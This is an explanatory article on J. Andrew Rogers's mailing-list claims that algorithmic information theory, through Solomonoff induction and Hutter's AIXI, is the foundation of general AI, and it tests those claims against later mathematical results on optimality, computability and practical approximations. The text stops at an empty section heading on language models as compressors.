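# J. Andrew Rogers on algorithmic information theory as the foundation of general AI

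## What theory was Rogers drawing on?

Algorithmic information theory is the study of how much information an object contains, measured by the length of the programs that produce it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently founded the field in the 1960s. During the 2000s the programmer J. Andrew Rogers argued on several internet mailing lists that the field already supplied the foundation of general artificial intelligence, meaning a machine that can learn tasks of any kind. He thought the remaining work was to make the mathematics run on real computers.

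Rogers was writing about AI by at least 14 December 1999, when he told the Extropians list that awareness is the recognition of a pattern in information (Rogers 1999, *Re: AI*). He signed his early messages "James Rogers" and the later ones "J. Andrew Rogers". Both names are his, because when a subscriber to the SL4 list asked about an assertion "James" had made, he answered under the longer name on 10 April 2004 and treated the assertion as his own (Rogers 2004, *Re: AI timeframes*). On 10 September 2003 he told SL4 that he had just moved his code from Python to C++, and described it as "an extremely scalable Solomonoff induction engine" (Rogers 2003, *Progress, and One road or many to AI?*). A later LessWrong account, j_andrew_rogers, has comments on parallel computing and many other subjects.

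The lists shared many readers. The oldest was the Extropians list, a forum for optimists about future technology, which was succeeded by Extropy-chat. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, praised the Extropians list's futurism but reported complaints that it neglected practical matters. He set up a separate list for people who wanted to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, and later founded SL4, named after the top level of his scale of "future shock". Information theory was already in dispute on SL4 by 3 December 2000, when the AI developer Ben Goertzel denied in *RE: Is generalisation a limit to intelligence?* that it was a solid basis for AI. Goertzel ran the AGI list for people trying to build general AI. Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist whose work Rogers most often cited, linked to the AGI list's discussions of 2002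 and 2003 from the web page for his conference paper *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000). He also reprinted part of an exchange between Goertzel and Rogers, without naming them, as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*.

When another subscriber to the extropy-chat list asked Rogers for his sources, he recommended the papers of Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, and the work behind them by Kolmogorov, Solomonoff and Leonid Levin (Rogers, *Structure of AI*, 21 November 2004). For a textbook he recommended Li and Vitányi, as he had on the Extropians list three years before (Rogers, *Re: Solomonoff vs Bayes*, 2001). He thought Chaitin's work was mostly irrelevant.

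### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, a machine that can run any program. A string that repeats "01" a million times has two million characters, but a one-line program can print it, so its complexity is perhaps a few hundred bits. A record of a million fair coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, is half as long but has a complexity of about a million bits, because there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that contains the whole record and prints it.

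The "almost certainly" comes from counting. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−20) programs shorter than n−20 bits. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself, and n flips of a fair coin are very unlikely to produce one of them.

Rogers (2003) used the endless stream "194719471947..." as his own example in *Pattern representation and Solomonoff*, which he posted to SL4 on 16 September. A short fragment such as "4719" has no visible regularity, but the whole stream has low complexity because one line of Python generates it.

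The choice of universal computer changes K(x) by at most a constant. If a 5,000-bit program can translate from machine A to machine B, then any program for A also runs on B with that translator in front of it, so a string's complexity on B exceeds its complexity on A by at most 5,000 bits. A difference of that size hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it can outweigh everything else in the complexity of a fifty-bit string.

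No program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose one could, and it were 10,000 bits long. A programmer could then wrap it in a loop that goes through all strings in order of length, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The loop adds a few hundred bits. The combined program, under 11,000 bits long, would print a string that, by the definition of complexity, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. That is a contradiction, so the program for K cannot exist.

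Trying every program shorter than x also fails to compute K(x). Some of these programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones. A long search can still find shorter and shorter programs for x, which lowers the upper bound on K(x), but in general there is no way to know whether the latest bound is the true value.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff wanted to predict what comes next in a sequence of observations. His method, Solomonoff induction, combines the predictions of all programs consistent with the data, giving shorter programs more weight. He first presented the theory in 1960 and published it in full in 1964. Rogers dated the basic theory to the late 1970s, which is well over a decade too late, though the proof that the method works does date from 1978.

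The weights make up the universal prior. *Ray J. Solomonoff*, a Monash University page, has the formula as a sum of 2^(−length) over the descriptions of the data. For a sequence that may continue, the sum takes in every program whose output begins with the data so far:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x

Here x is the data, ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and M(x) is the weight given to x before it is seen. The factor 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance that ℓ(p) tosses of a fair coin produce the program p. M(x) is therefore the chance that a universal computer, running a program of random bits, produces output that starts with x. For each sequence of random bits that yields x, the definition counts only the shortest initial stretch that is enough to produce it, which keeps the sum from exceeding 1.

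Suppose two programs fit the data so far, one of 10 bits and one of 20. The first has weight 2^(−10), or 1 in 1,024, and the second has weight 2^(−20), or 1 in 1,048,576, so the shorter program counts 1,024 times as much. If it predicts that the next bit is 1, the longer one predicts 0, and no other programs fit, the weighted vote gives 1 a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. If the next bit is actually 0, the shorter program is eliminated and the longer one gets all the weight. Many longer programs can together match a shorter one. If 1,024 different 20-bit programs all predicted 0, the vote would be tied.

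In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) traces the theory's ingredients to much older ideas. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, and Occam's razor prefers the simple ones. Probability theory supplies the rule for shifting weight from programs that don't fit the facts to programs that do. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) defend the combination as an answer to the problem of induction, the question of what justifies reasoning from past cases to future ones.

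A preference for short programs might look like a matter of taste. Solomonoff's 1978 theorem is the reason to take it more seriously. Let some computable source μ produce the bits, possibly with an element of chance. At each step, compare the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the next bit being 1 with the probability under μ. Square the difference, and add up the squares over the whole sequence, however long it runs. The expected total is at most

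(ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities. For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, the limit is about 35.

The proof turns on the fact that the true source has a vote too. Its weight is at least 2^(−K(μ)), so the combined vote never gives the data less than 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives them. On a logarithmic scale this means that Solomonoff induction loses at most K(μ) bits, in total and forever, to a rival who knew μ from the start. A standard inequality, Pinsker's, turns the limit on lost bits into a limit on squared differences and brings in the factor ln 2 / 2. (Strictly, this version of the vote runs over computable sources of probability. Going back to single programs changes the limit by at most a constant.)

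The theorem limits the distance from the best possible probabilities, so the figure of 35 does not count wrong guesses. Any predictor of a fair coin guesses wrong half the time, and the best it can do is assign each side a probability of one half. For a 100-bit source, Solomonoff induction can be expected to be more than 0.1 away from the true probability at most about 3,500 times, even in an infinite sequence. The theorem does not establish when these errors occur, and it applies only to computable sources.

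In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2003), Solomonoff extended such convergence theorems from sequences to unordered sets and to sets of paired items. No one can run these predictors exactly, because computing M(x) would require knowing what every program eventually outputs. Solomonoff listed incomputability, along with completeness, among the method's features. On 13 May 2001, Rogers agreed with another member of the Extropians list that real agents can only approximate a Solomonoff predictor, and added that a small enough predictor does no better than a coin toss on a complex enough problem.

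### Prediction and compression

Rogers wrote about predicting data and compressing data interchangeably, which the mathematics allows. If a predictor gives probability p to the symbol that occurs next, an ideal code stores that symbol in −log₂ p bits. A technique called arithmetic coding comes within a bit or two of the ideal total for a whole message. The receiver can decode the message by running the same predictor.

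The more accurate a predictor's probabilities are, the shorter the code it can produce. A predictor with no information about the next bit gives each possible value a probability of 0.5, so each bit takes one full bit to encode and nothing is saved. A predictor that gives the correct value a probability of 0.9 every time needs only 0.152 bits for each, or about 152 bits for 1,000. If the value it favors is correct only nine times in ten, each miss takes 3.3 bits and the total rises to about 469. An overconfident predictor that assigns 0.99 but is also right nine times in ten needs about 677 bits.

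A compressor can also predict the next bit of a string, by compressing the string once with a 0 appended and once with a 1 appended. The continuation with the shorter code is the better prediction, and each bit of difference doubles the odds in its favour. The universal prior M is the extreme case of this link between compression and prediction. A string x with a short program has a large M(x), and −log₂ M(x) is never more than a constant above the string's Kolmogorov complexity.

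Rogers used a longer version of his "1947" stream to show what this means for a machine with limited memory. The four digits change after every 1,000 repetitions, and after 1,000 different patterns the whole series starts again, so one full round takes four million characters. A program that stores the characters one by one, with room for three million, runs out of memory before the series repeats, so the changes of pattern look random to it. A program that compresses the stream better, by storing patterns and patterns of patterns, has room to reach the second round and recognise the repetition.

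### AIXI

Hutter extended Solomonoff induction, which only predicts observations, to agents that also act. In *is the mind a computer*, a message to the p2p-research list on 12 November 2009, Rogers credited him with the "first proper derivation" of a formal model of universal intelligence. Hutter presented the model, AIXI, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, submitted on 3 April 2000.

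Hutter's 2003 exposition starts by observing that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, since a machine could search every line of play, but would not do the same for driving a car, because nobody has written down exactly what the problem is. Hutter offers AIXI as that missing definition. In each cycle, an agent performs an action, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime. If it knew the probabilities that govern its environment, it could use ordinary decision theory to calculate the expected total reward of each course of action and choose the highest. In practice it does not know them, so Hutter replaced them with a version of Solomonoff's universal prior.

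In cycle k, AIXI chooses the action

aₖ = argmax{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the curly brackets hold what each operation ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- q is a program for the universal computer, and stands for one possible environment. The last sum takes in every q that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, outputs exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. Programs that contradict what the agent has already seen drop out.
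- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of that program, with ℓ(q) its length in bits, just as in Solomonoff induction.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from the present cycle k to the last cycle m, the end of the agent's lifetime.
- Σ{oₖrₖ} adds up over all the observations and rewards that the environment might return in cycle k. Together with the weights, it produces an expected reward, up to a scaling factor that is the same for every action.
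- max{aₘ} picks the best action in the final cycle. The dots stand for the same pair of operations, a max and a sum, in each cycle between.
- argmax{aₖ} returns the action itself: the one to take now, on the assumption that the agent also chooses as well as possible in every later cycle.

Suppose that one cycle remains and two programs fit the agent's history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so the agent gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. In the first program's environment, going left earns a reward of 1 and going right earns nothing. In the second, going left earns nothing and going right earns 5. The expected reward is 0.8 for left and 1.0 for right, so AIXI goes right, although the likelier environment gives no reward for it. If more cycles remained, the choice would also reveal which environment is real. The alternating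 max and Σ operations include the value of that information, so Hutter needed no separate rule for exploration.

Hutter claims to have "strong arguments" that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, assuming only that the environment's probabilities are computable. Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI itself cannot be computed, because the last sum runs over all programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* therefore treats the model as a formal picture of what AI should construct rather than a blueprint. Hutter's remedy was AIXItl, a computable version that considers only programs of length l and running time t. In his November 2004 message, Rogers called the pure form "utterly intractable" and mainly blamed universal induction.

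## What did Rogers claim, and does the mathematics support it?

Rogers made his main claims for the theory in two messages, five years apart. The first, on 21 November 2004, answered Samantha Atkins, an extropy-chat subscriber who had searched for algorithmic information theory, found a lot of work by Chaitin, and asked what was accessible and relevant to AI. Rogers replied that Chaitin worked in the same field of mathematics but mostly on other questions. He then summarized the theory, "rather crudely" as he put it. He said that universal induction, decision theory and "some other bits" combine into a mathematical definition of intelligence, from which one can derive systems that are provably "universally optimal predictors and decision makers". He claimed that every intelligent system has to be a derivative of this model "in some fashion". He added that the pure model is intractable, mainly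 because of the induction, so general AI reduces to tractable induction, an old problem in theoretical computer science.

Rogers sent the other message to the p2p-research list on 12 November 2009. Earlier that day, Ryan Lanham had come across *Machine Super Intelligence*, the doctoral dissertation of Shane Legg, who worked with Hutter. Lanham then remarked that Legg hardly cited mainstream AI researchers. Rogers thought Legg had little reason to. He wrote that nearly all mainstream AI was "baseless" because no strong theory explained why any of it should work, and that the parts with some validity were generally very narrow cases of the algorithmic-information model. He also compared AIXI to the Turing machine, saying that both models reveal deep equivalences between systems that look very different, and that real machines can only approximate either one.

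On SL4, Rogers approached the subject through memory and compression. His message about the "1947" stream compared three programs: one that stores single characters, a statistical model of four-character patterns that saves about three quarters of the space, and one that stores patterns of patterns. He concluded that an implementation's efficiency depends on the Kolmogorov complexity of the patterns it can store without loss in a finite memory, and that more efficient implementations recognise more abstract patterns. This is sound as a measure of storage, since no program can pack a string into much less space than its Kolmogorov complexity.

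But the measure leaves out time, and Rogers asked readers to assume, for the purposes of the message, that computing the patterns was "a non-issue". Yudkowsky had already objected on the same list to a similar definition by Goertzel, who defined a pattern in something as a simpler representation of it. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Patterns and intelligence*, proposed instead that a useful pattern is one that takes less computation. He used the example of chess, where the computer Deep Blue followed much simpler procedures than Garry Kasparov and so had the stronger patterns by Goertzel's definition. Yet Kasparov played about as well while considering roughly two moves a second, against two billion for Deep Blue by Yudkowsky's figures (the usual figure is 200 million). A measure that counts only memory has the same weakness as Goertzel's definition, because a program that takes a century to find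 a pattern scores as well as one that takes a second.

An earlier SL4 message is probably also by Rogers. In December 2000, Goertzel denied that information theory was a solid basis for AI, in reply to an unnamed correspondent. The correspondent had argued that universal prediction schemes reach the lowest possible error rate on data from any finite-state machine, a device with a limited number of internal states. He or she added that humans appear to be such machines, because computers can predict the "random" sequences that people make up. Rogers made both points under his own name on the Extropians list that month, the one about human randomness in *Immortality* and the one about prediction in *Finite state machinery*. Goertzel accepted the theorems but thought the experiments with human sequences had many other explanations. He was right, because a biased coin is also more predictable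 than chance, and this tells us nothing about its internal states. His larger objection was that the argument assumed that "minds embody general optimal predictive schemes", when most of what makes real minds interesting is how they cope with too little memory and time.

### How good is the ideal predictor?

The best mathematical support for Rogers is the inequality behind Solomonoff's 1978 theorem. For every computable predictor ν and any data x,

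M(x) ≥ w(ν) × ν(x)

where ν(x) is the probability that ν gives to x, and w(ν) is the weight of ν, roughly 2^(−K(ν)). This is the dominance inequality. In code lengths, it means that Solomonoff induction never needs more than about K(ν) bits beyond what ν needs. Suppose a rival predictor has a program of 50,000 bits and compresses a book to 2 million bits. Solomonoff induction then compresses the book to about 2.05 million bits or fewer.

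Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that a bound of this kind holds on every sequence. Solomonoff's 1978 theorem assumed that a computable source had produced the data, but here the source can be anything, and the ideal predictor still does nearly as well as any computable rival. "Universally optimal" is therefore a fair description for prediction, subject to the allowance of K(ν) bits. If the rival's program were 10 million bits long, the upper bound for the book would be 12 million bits, more than a book of a million characters takes up uncompressed.

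No computable predictor can give the same guarantee. Sterkenburg presents a simple version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence in which each bit is the value to which the predictor gives the lower probability. This sequence is computable, since its program needs only the predictor and a short loop. But the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half, so its log loss at every step is at least one bit higher than that of a predictor programmed with the sequence.

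Rogers had noticed something similar in 2001, when he wrote in *Solomonoff vs Bayes*, on the Extropians list, that small predictors sometimes do worse than a coin toss. He blamed a lack of memory or experience. That November, in *Intelligence scaling*, he repeated the point about models too small for their subject and suggested that it might explain the spread of religious belief. Putnam's argument shows that extra memory does not remove the problem. A larger predictor can learn the sequence that the smaller one failed to predict, but it will fail on another sequence that is not much more complex than the larger predictor itself.

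### Must every intelligent system derive from it?

The dominance inequality limits how much better any computable predictor can score than the ideal, whatever method that predictor uses. It therefore cannot show that a successful predictor works by weighting programs according to their length, or that evolution or an engineer could arrive at one only by starting from Solomonoff's formula and cutting it down.

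Allowing very rough approximations, as Rogers's "in some fashion" might, doesn't close the gap. Sterkenburg shows that for any computable prediction method, one can pick a universal computer and a set of limits under which the method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. For instance, one can choose a computer that runs the method from a one-bit program and needs more than a thousand bits for every other program. If programs are limited to a thousand bits, only the chosen method contributes to the prediction. This works equally well for an excellent predictor and for one that gives the next bit a 90% chance of being 0 regardless of the data. If every method qualifies, the claim that all intelligent systems are derivatives of the model is true but uninformative about intelligence. A stronger version would have to specify which derivations count, and Rogers's two messages do not.

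The same problem affects his dismissal of mainstream AI in 2009. Some established methods are narrow cases of the theory in a useful sense. For example, a Bayesian predictor that mixes all models that look back four characters applies Solomonoff's formula to a much smaller set of models. But it is hard to see what deriving a rule-based medical system or a chess program from the theory would explain. Mainstream machine learning also had a theoretical basis by then. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971, and Leslie Valiant in 1984, had published theories that give limits on how often a rule fitted to a random sample will be wrong about new examples from the same source. These results require the designer to choose a restricted class of rules beforehand, so they do not amount to a theory of general intelligence, and Rogers would have had a stronger case if he had criticized only that.

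### Is AIXI like the Turing machine?

The comparison is reasonable as a description of method. A member of the AGI list who signed as Jan also made it, in notes on a talk by Hutter. The method in those notes is to define intelligence first for a machine with unlimited space and time, as Turing did for computation, and then to look for approximations.

Sterkenburg finds a closer parallel in the mathematics. No computable function that gives an answer for every input can imitate all the others of that kind. If f(i, x) did, where i is the number of the function to imitate, then g(x) = f(x, x) + 1 would also be computable and always give an answer, yet for every i it would differ from function number i on the input i. A universal program does exist if we also allow programs that sometimes run forever. Levin did much the same for probabilities. He allowed weights that a computer can approach from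 below without ever being able to determine how close it is, and the universal prior belongs to this wider class.

The parallel does not extend to predictions. Predicting the next bit requires dividing one value of M by another, and Sterkenburg proves that no computer can approach the result steadily from below. A better approximation of M can give a worse prediction, and nobody can tell when the prediction is nearly right. A laptop falls short of a Turing machine in a much milder way, because its memory is limited. It carries out every step exactly until its memory is full, and any computation that finishes on a Turing machine will finish on a laptop with enough memory.

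The equivalences that Rogers mentioned let a theorist use whichever model of computation is convenient, because Turing machines, Alonzo Church's lambda calculus and the usual programming languages all compute the same functions. AIXI differs here too, because the choice of universal computer can change everything the agent does.

### What happened to "universally optimal"?

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed universal computers on which AIXI behaves very badly. One construction starts with any computable policy, a rule that fixes an action for every possible history. If the policy is "do nothing", the construction uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, then gives zero reward forever once it does anything else, an outcome they call hell. They give this environment a weight of one half and multiply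 all the ordinary weights by ε/2, where ε is a small number.

With ε = 0.01, the agent gives the hell environment a probability of 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the expected reward for any other action is at most 0.0099. As long as doing nothing has an expected reward above 0.01 under the ordinary weights, AIXI does nothing. The 99% never changes, because the hell environment and the normal one produce the same observations for an agent that does nothing. Leike and Hutter named these weights the dogmatic prior. If the policy is instead a way of guessing bits that is right only one time in three, AIXI can stick to it even though a coin toss would get more reward.

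The same weights barely affect prediction. They include all the ordinary weights divided by 200, so by the dominance inequality a predictor that uses them loses at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, over a sequence of any length. A predictor sees each outcome whatever it predicted, so it soon gets evidence against a bad starting weight, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Hutter had proved that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own course of action, but the proof does not cover what it learns about the alternatives. When AIXI plans only one step ahead, the threat of hell no longer deters it, and it succeeds at predicting sequences again.

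Another construction, for agents with a fixed lifetime, uses a universal computer that scrambles each action with random bits before passing it to the environment. All actions then have the same expected reward, so every policy is optimal.

When Rogers wrote in 2004, Hutter had already proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For example, suppose a rival policy never did worse than "do nothing" and sometimes did better. The rival must act at some point. Some computable environment leads to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that does nothing and 0 forever to one that acts. The rival does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. The same proof works for any policy,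 so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from other policies.

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives a definition of intelligence much like the one Rogers had described three years earlier. They wanted a single measure for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chat-bots. An agent's score is its expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight for simpler ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score, provided that its weights and the test's weights come from the same universal computer. Leike and Hutter showed that without this match, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also showed that ordinary AIXI can score close to 0 on a rigged test while some other agent scores close to 1, and that there is a test on which doing nothing is almost the best possible policy.

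Leike and Hutter agree that the computers in their examples are unnatural, but they know of no principle that picks out the natural ones. One could require a short translator between the chosen computer and a reference computer, but somebody would still have to choose the reference. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank computers by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the ranking he wanted does not exist. So the theory does define intelligence mathematically, as Rogers claimed, but the choice of computer can reverse the definition's results.

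Extra exploration helps somewhat. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores more than AIXI, and in every computable environment its average shortfall from the best achievable reward shrinks towards zero, whichever universal computer it uses. AIXI does not meet this standard. However, BayesExp has to try actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and an agent can also meet the standard by entering a trap where no action can improve its reward. Leike and Hutter concluded that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain". Rogers's description of the model as a universally optimal predictor has held up much better than his description of it as a universally optimal decision maker.

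### Does general AI reduce to tractable induction?

In computer science, one problem reduces to another if a solution to the second would also solve the first. Even with a fast and accurate predictor, AIXI would still have to choose its actions by comparing possible futures. With ten actions and ten possible observations in each cycle, the next twenty cycles could go 10^40 ways. Perfect play in chess is still out of reach, even though the rules are known. Rogers blamed induction "primarily" for AIXI's intractability, which allows for other causes, but his reduction omits them. A defender could say that a good predictor would learn from experts which moves to make, so that planning becomes a kind of prediction. This works where there are experts to learn from, but it doesn't settle how an agent should explore when there are none.

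The word "reduced" also makes the induction half of the problem sound simpler than it is. Three years before Rogers recommended Legg's work to Lanham, Legg had shown in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that powerful computable predictors exist but must be very complex. Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what anyone can prove about such predictors beyond a moderate level of complexity. A search for tractable induction therefore cannot produce a computable algorithm as simple and general as Solomonoff's formula.

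Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal gives much guidance to people who build such predictors. Any computable approximation loses the universal guarantee, which was the reason for approximating the ideal. Two computable approximations also need not agree in the long run, although different universal computers do. In Sterkenburg's view, the ideal then offers little more than advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible. He would rather have designers study a method's inductive bias, the assumptions that make it succeed on some data and fail on others. Rogers's favourite among his three programs had such a bias. By his account, it was by far the best at storing patterns made of other patterns and the worst on truly random data.

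## Can universal induction be made practical?

Rogers argued with Goertzel about computing resources on the AGI list two years before he told extropy-chat that general AI comes down to tractable induction. On 2 November 2002, Goertzel wrote that there is a "general problem of intelligence" and that solving it requires infinite computational resources. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, and argued that any finite system will achieve some of those goals better than others. He thought Hutter and Schmidhuber's mathematics basically confirmed this.

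Rogers asked what infinite resources had to do with it. He called Goertzel's worry the "jack of all trades, ace of none" problem, and replied that a properly designed system would adapt until it was highly tuned to the problems it met regularly, as people do. He liked Hutter and Schmidhuber's work "with some reservations". He wrote that some of its implicit assumptions were wrong and led readers to ignore things that deserved a more critical look. He apologized for not being "at liberty" to explain.

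Goertzel answered that if intelligence means maximizing some quantity while interacting with a changing environment, then AIXI describes a program that can maximize any such quantity, given infinite memory and an infinitely fast processor. AIXItl needs neither, and he described it as matching any program up to a chosen length, within constant factors. He warned that the constants could be enormous, because AIXItl essentially tries every program to find the best one.

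Goertzel also sketched a simpler system of the same kind, made of a data store, a main program and a metaprogram. The metaprogram records the system's complete internal state and sensory input in the data store. It then searches all programs below a certain size for the one with the highest expected score, given those records, and installs it as the new main program. Goertzel concluded that, for anyone who accepts such a definition of intelligence, building general AI is "basically a problem of dealing with the issues of space and time efficiency". He accepted that Roger Penrose could still be right that minds need quantum gravity, if no other hardware were fast enough in practice, but he strongly doubted it.

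Goertzel accepted that adaptation lets a system solve more problems. But he adapted a saying of Chaitin's about theorems and formal systems, writing, "You can't solve a twenty-pound problem with a ten-pound AGI program." He wrote that any finite system can solve zero percent of the problems that mathematics can formulate.

Rogers and Goertzel both accepted Hutter's model as an answer for machines with unlimited computing resources, and both thought the remaining work was to make something like it efficient. Rogers's question was fair, because people also solve zero percent of those problems, so an AI could match them without doing any better. The two mainly disagreed about the practical value of Hutter's work, which Goertzel thought was limited. Goertzel noticed that Rogers was hinting at something else, and remarked that since Rogers wouldn't say what, it was "not a very interesting topic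 of conversation".

### How small would the exponent have to be?

Hutter's *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* includes an unsigned answer to Goertzel. Its writer concedes that Hutter implies "a really ugly tractability problem", but estimates that in practice the exponent can be small enough for human-level AGI on silicon. The computation required still "does hit a ramp sooner than later". The writer was probably Rogers, since this excerpt comes directly after Goertzel's reply to him. Rogers made a similar argument about exponents on SL4 the next year.

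The exponent in Hutter's mathematics is l, the maximum program length in AIXItl. Before it acts, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a fixed length for programs of at most l bits that provably never predict more reward than their own policy can be expected to earn. In each cycle, it runs each of these programs for at most t steps and takes the action of the one that predicts the highest reward. Without the proofs, a bad program could be selected every time by predicting an enormous reward.

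Hutter puts the computation time on the order of t × 2^l. If l is 100 bits, or less than thirteen characters of text, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 programs, and a computer that ran 10^18 of them a second would take some 40,000 years to choose one action. Each further bit doubles the time, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more bits. For programs of a thousand characters, or 8,000 bits, the number of candidates has more than 2,400 digits. Hutter nevertheless described the situation as "not as bad as it could be", since the factor 2^l is a constant that does not grow with t.

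Suppose a cleverer search reduced the factor to 2^(αl), where α is less than 1. If α were 0.1, the 100-bit case would require running only 1,024 programs. But a human-level AI might well need a program of a million bits (125 kilobytes). Searching that space with 10^18 trials, or about 2^60, would require an α of 0.00006. The search would have to find a good program while ignoring nearly all of the 2^1,000,000 candidates, which it could do only with excellent information about where good programs are. The unsigned message contains neither a value for the exponent nor a derivation. If Rogers wrote it, he based the estimate on work he would not disclose, and nobody on the list could check it.

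### Rogers's induction engine

Rogers was already optimistic about feasibility in December 2000, when he told the Extropians list that predicting a finite-state machine was "relatively trivial to implement in practice" and that an accurate predictor of the universe was almost certainly possible within a hundred years. On 10 September 2003 he reported to SL4 that, after years of work on his induction engine, "the hard part is mostly done". The C++ version ran at least a thousand times faster than the Python one and used memory at least ten times more efficiently. With the memory this freed, he wrote, the engine showed "convergence" on essentially every test collection that ought to show it, including English text, at a level "definitely comparable to human capability".

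He used "convergence" to mean that the engine needed less memory per character as it stored more data. In this message he wrote that the memory needs of Solomonoff induction grow exponentially with the complexity of the system being modelled, that regular data lower the effective exponent, and that convergence means an exponent below 1. This makes most sense if memory grows as a power of the amount of data. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, a hundred times as much data would need ten times as much memory. But needing less memory would not show that the engine could find the patterns quickly, and the 2^l in AIXItl applies to computation time.

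Rogers also wrote that the engine performed very close to the theoretical limit. He could have known this for artificial data from a generator he had written himself, but not for English, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of a text in general. The comparison with people was easier to check, because in 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and estimated from their guesses that English carries roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. Rogers could have posted his engine's figure for a public text, but his message gives no compression figures, data or code.

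Six days later Rogers conceded that "convergent" was perhaps an unfortunate word, and explained it with his three programs for the "1947" stream. He believed that the third kind, which stores patterns of patterns, existed only in the mathematics and in his own code, but Craig Nevill-Manning and Ian Witten had published a similar program, Sequitur, in 1997. It replaces repeated pairs of symbols with a new symbol, then does the same with pairs of the new symbols. Its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the input, so it is tractable, but it is far from universal induction. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but the digits have no known pattern of repetition for Sequitur to exploit, so it would treat them as random.

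Rogers claimed that his engine also kept an exhaustive index of patterns, but he did not publish the method. In November 2004 he told extropy-chat that the literature contained no useful and tractable approximation of universal induction, and he did not mention his own.

### Limits on computable predictors and agents

Legg's 2006 theorem is an exact version of Goertzel's saying about the ten-pound program. A computable predictor that can learn every computable sequence of complexity up to n bits must have a complexity of at least about n bits. Suppose a 10,000-bit predictor could learn every computable sequence of complexity up to 20,000 bits. Putnam's argument gives a sequence that the predictor never learns, generated by a program only a few hundred bits longer than the predictor. The sequence's complexity is therefore under 11,000 bits, so the predictor should have learned it, which is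 a contradiction.

The theorem is about guarantees that cover every sequence. A program can still learn many sequences more complex than itself if nobody constructed them to defeat it, so the theorem doesn't rule out the adaptive system that Rogers described to Goertzel. A programmer also doesn't have to write all the complexity by hand, because a short training program can build a very large predictor from data.

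Agents face a further obstacle. Sterkenburg explains that Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value, though nobody can tell when they have. In a second 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI's actions are not even limit computable. One difficulty is that a program cannot distinguish an exact tie between two actions from a difference too small to have shown up yet, so its choice may switch back and forth forever. Leike and Hutter also proved that a version of AIXI is limit computable if its expected reward only has to be within a small margin of the best. That version is still an ideal, because nobody can tell when its choice is final.

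### Monte Carlo AIXI

Joel Veness, Hutter and others built the first approximation of AIXI that ordinary computers could run, and published the full account in 2011. AIXI plans by comparing all possible futures. The approximation instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a sample of futures and focuses mostly on the promising ones.

For induction it uses context tree weighting, a compression method from 1995. The method mixes all models that predict the next bit from a variable number of preceding bits, and gives simpler models more weight. There are 458,330 such models if they can use at most five preceding bits, and about 210 billion if they can use six. But the models share most of their parts, so in the six-bit case the program can update the whole mixture by changing just seven stored records after each new bit. This avoids an exponential amount of computation, but the mixture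 leaves out nearly all programs.

Hutter's slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe the result as a single agent that learns to play tic-tac-toe, Pacman and poker from scratch. The poker was a toy version with three cards, and in Pacman the agent had only limited information about its surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to hunt the ghosts after eating a power pill. The blog post *Approximating Solomonoff Induction* still calls approximations based on context tree weighting "reasonably effective". So Rogers's 2004 verdict on the literature was a little too harsh. The induction half of this agent had been published nine years earlier, although nobody had yet built it into an AIXI agent.

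### Language models as compressors

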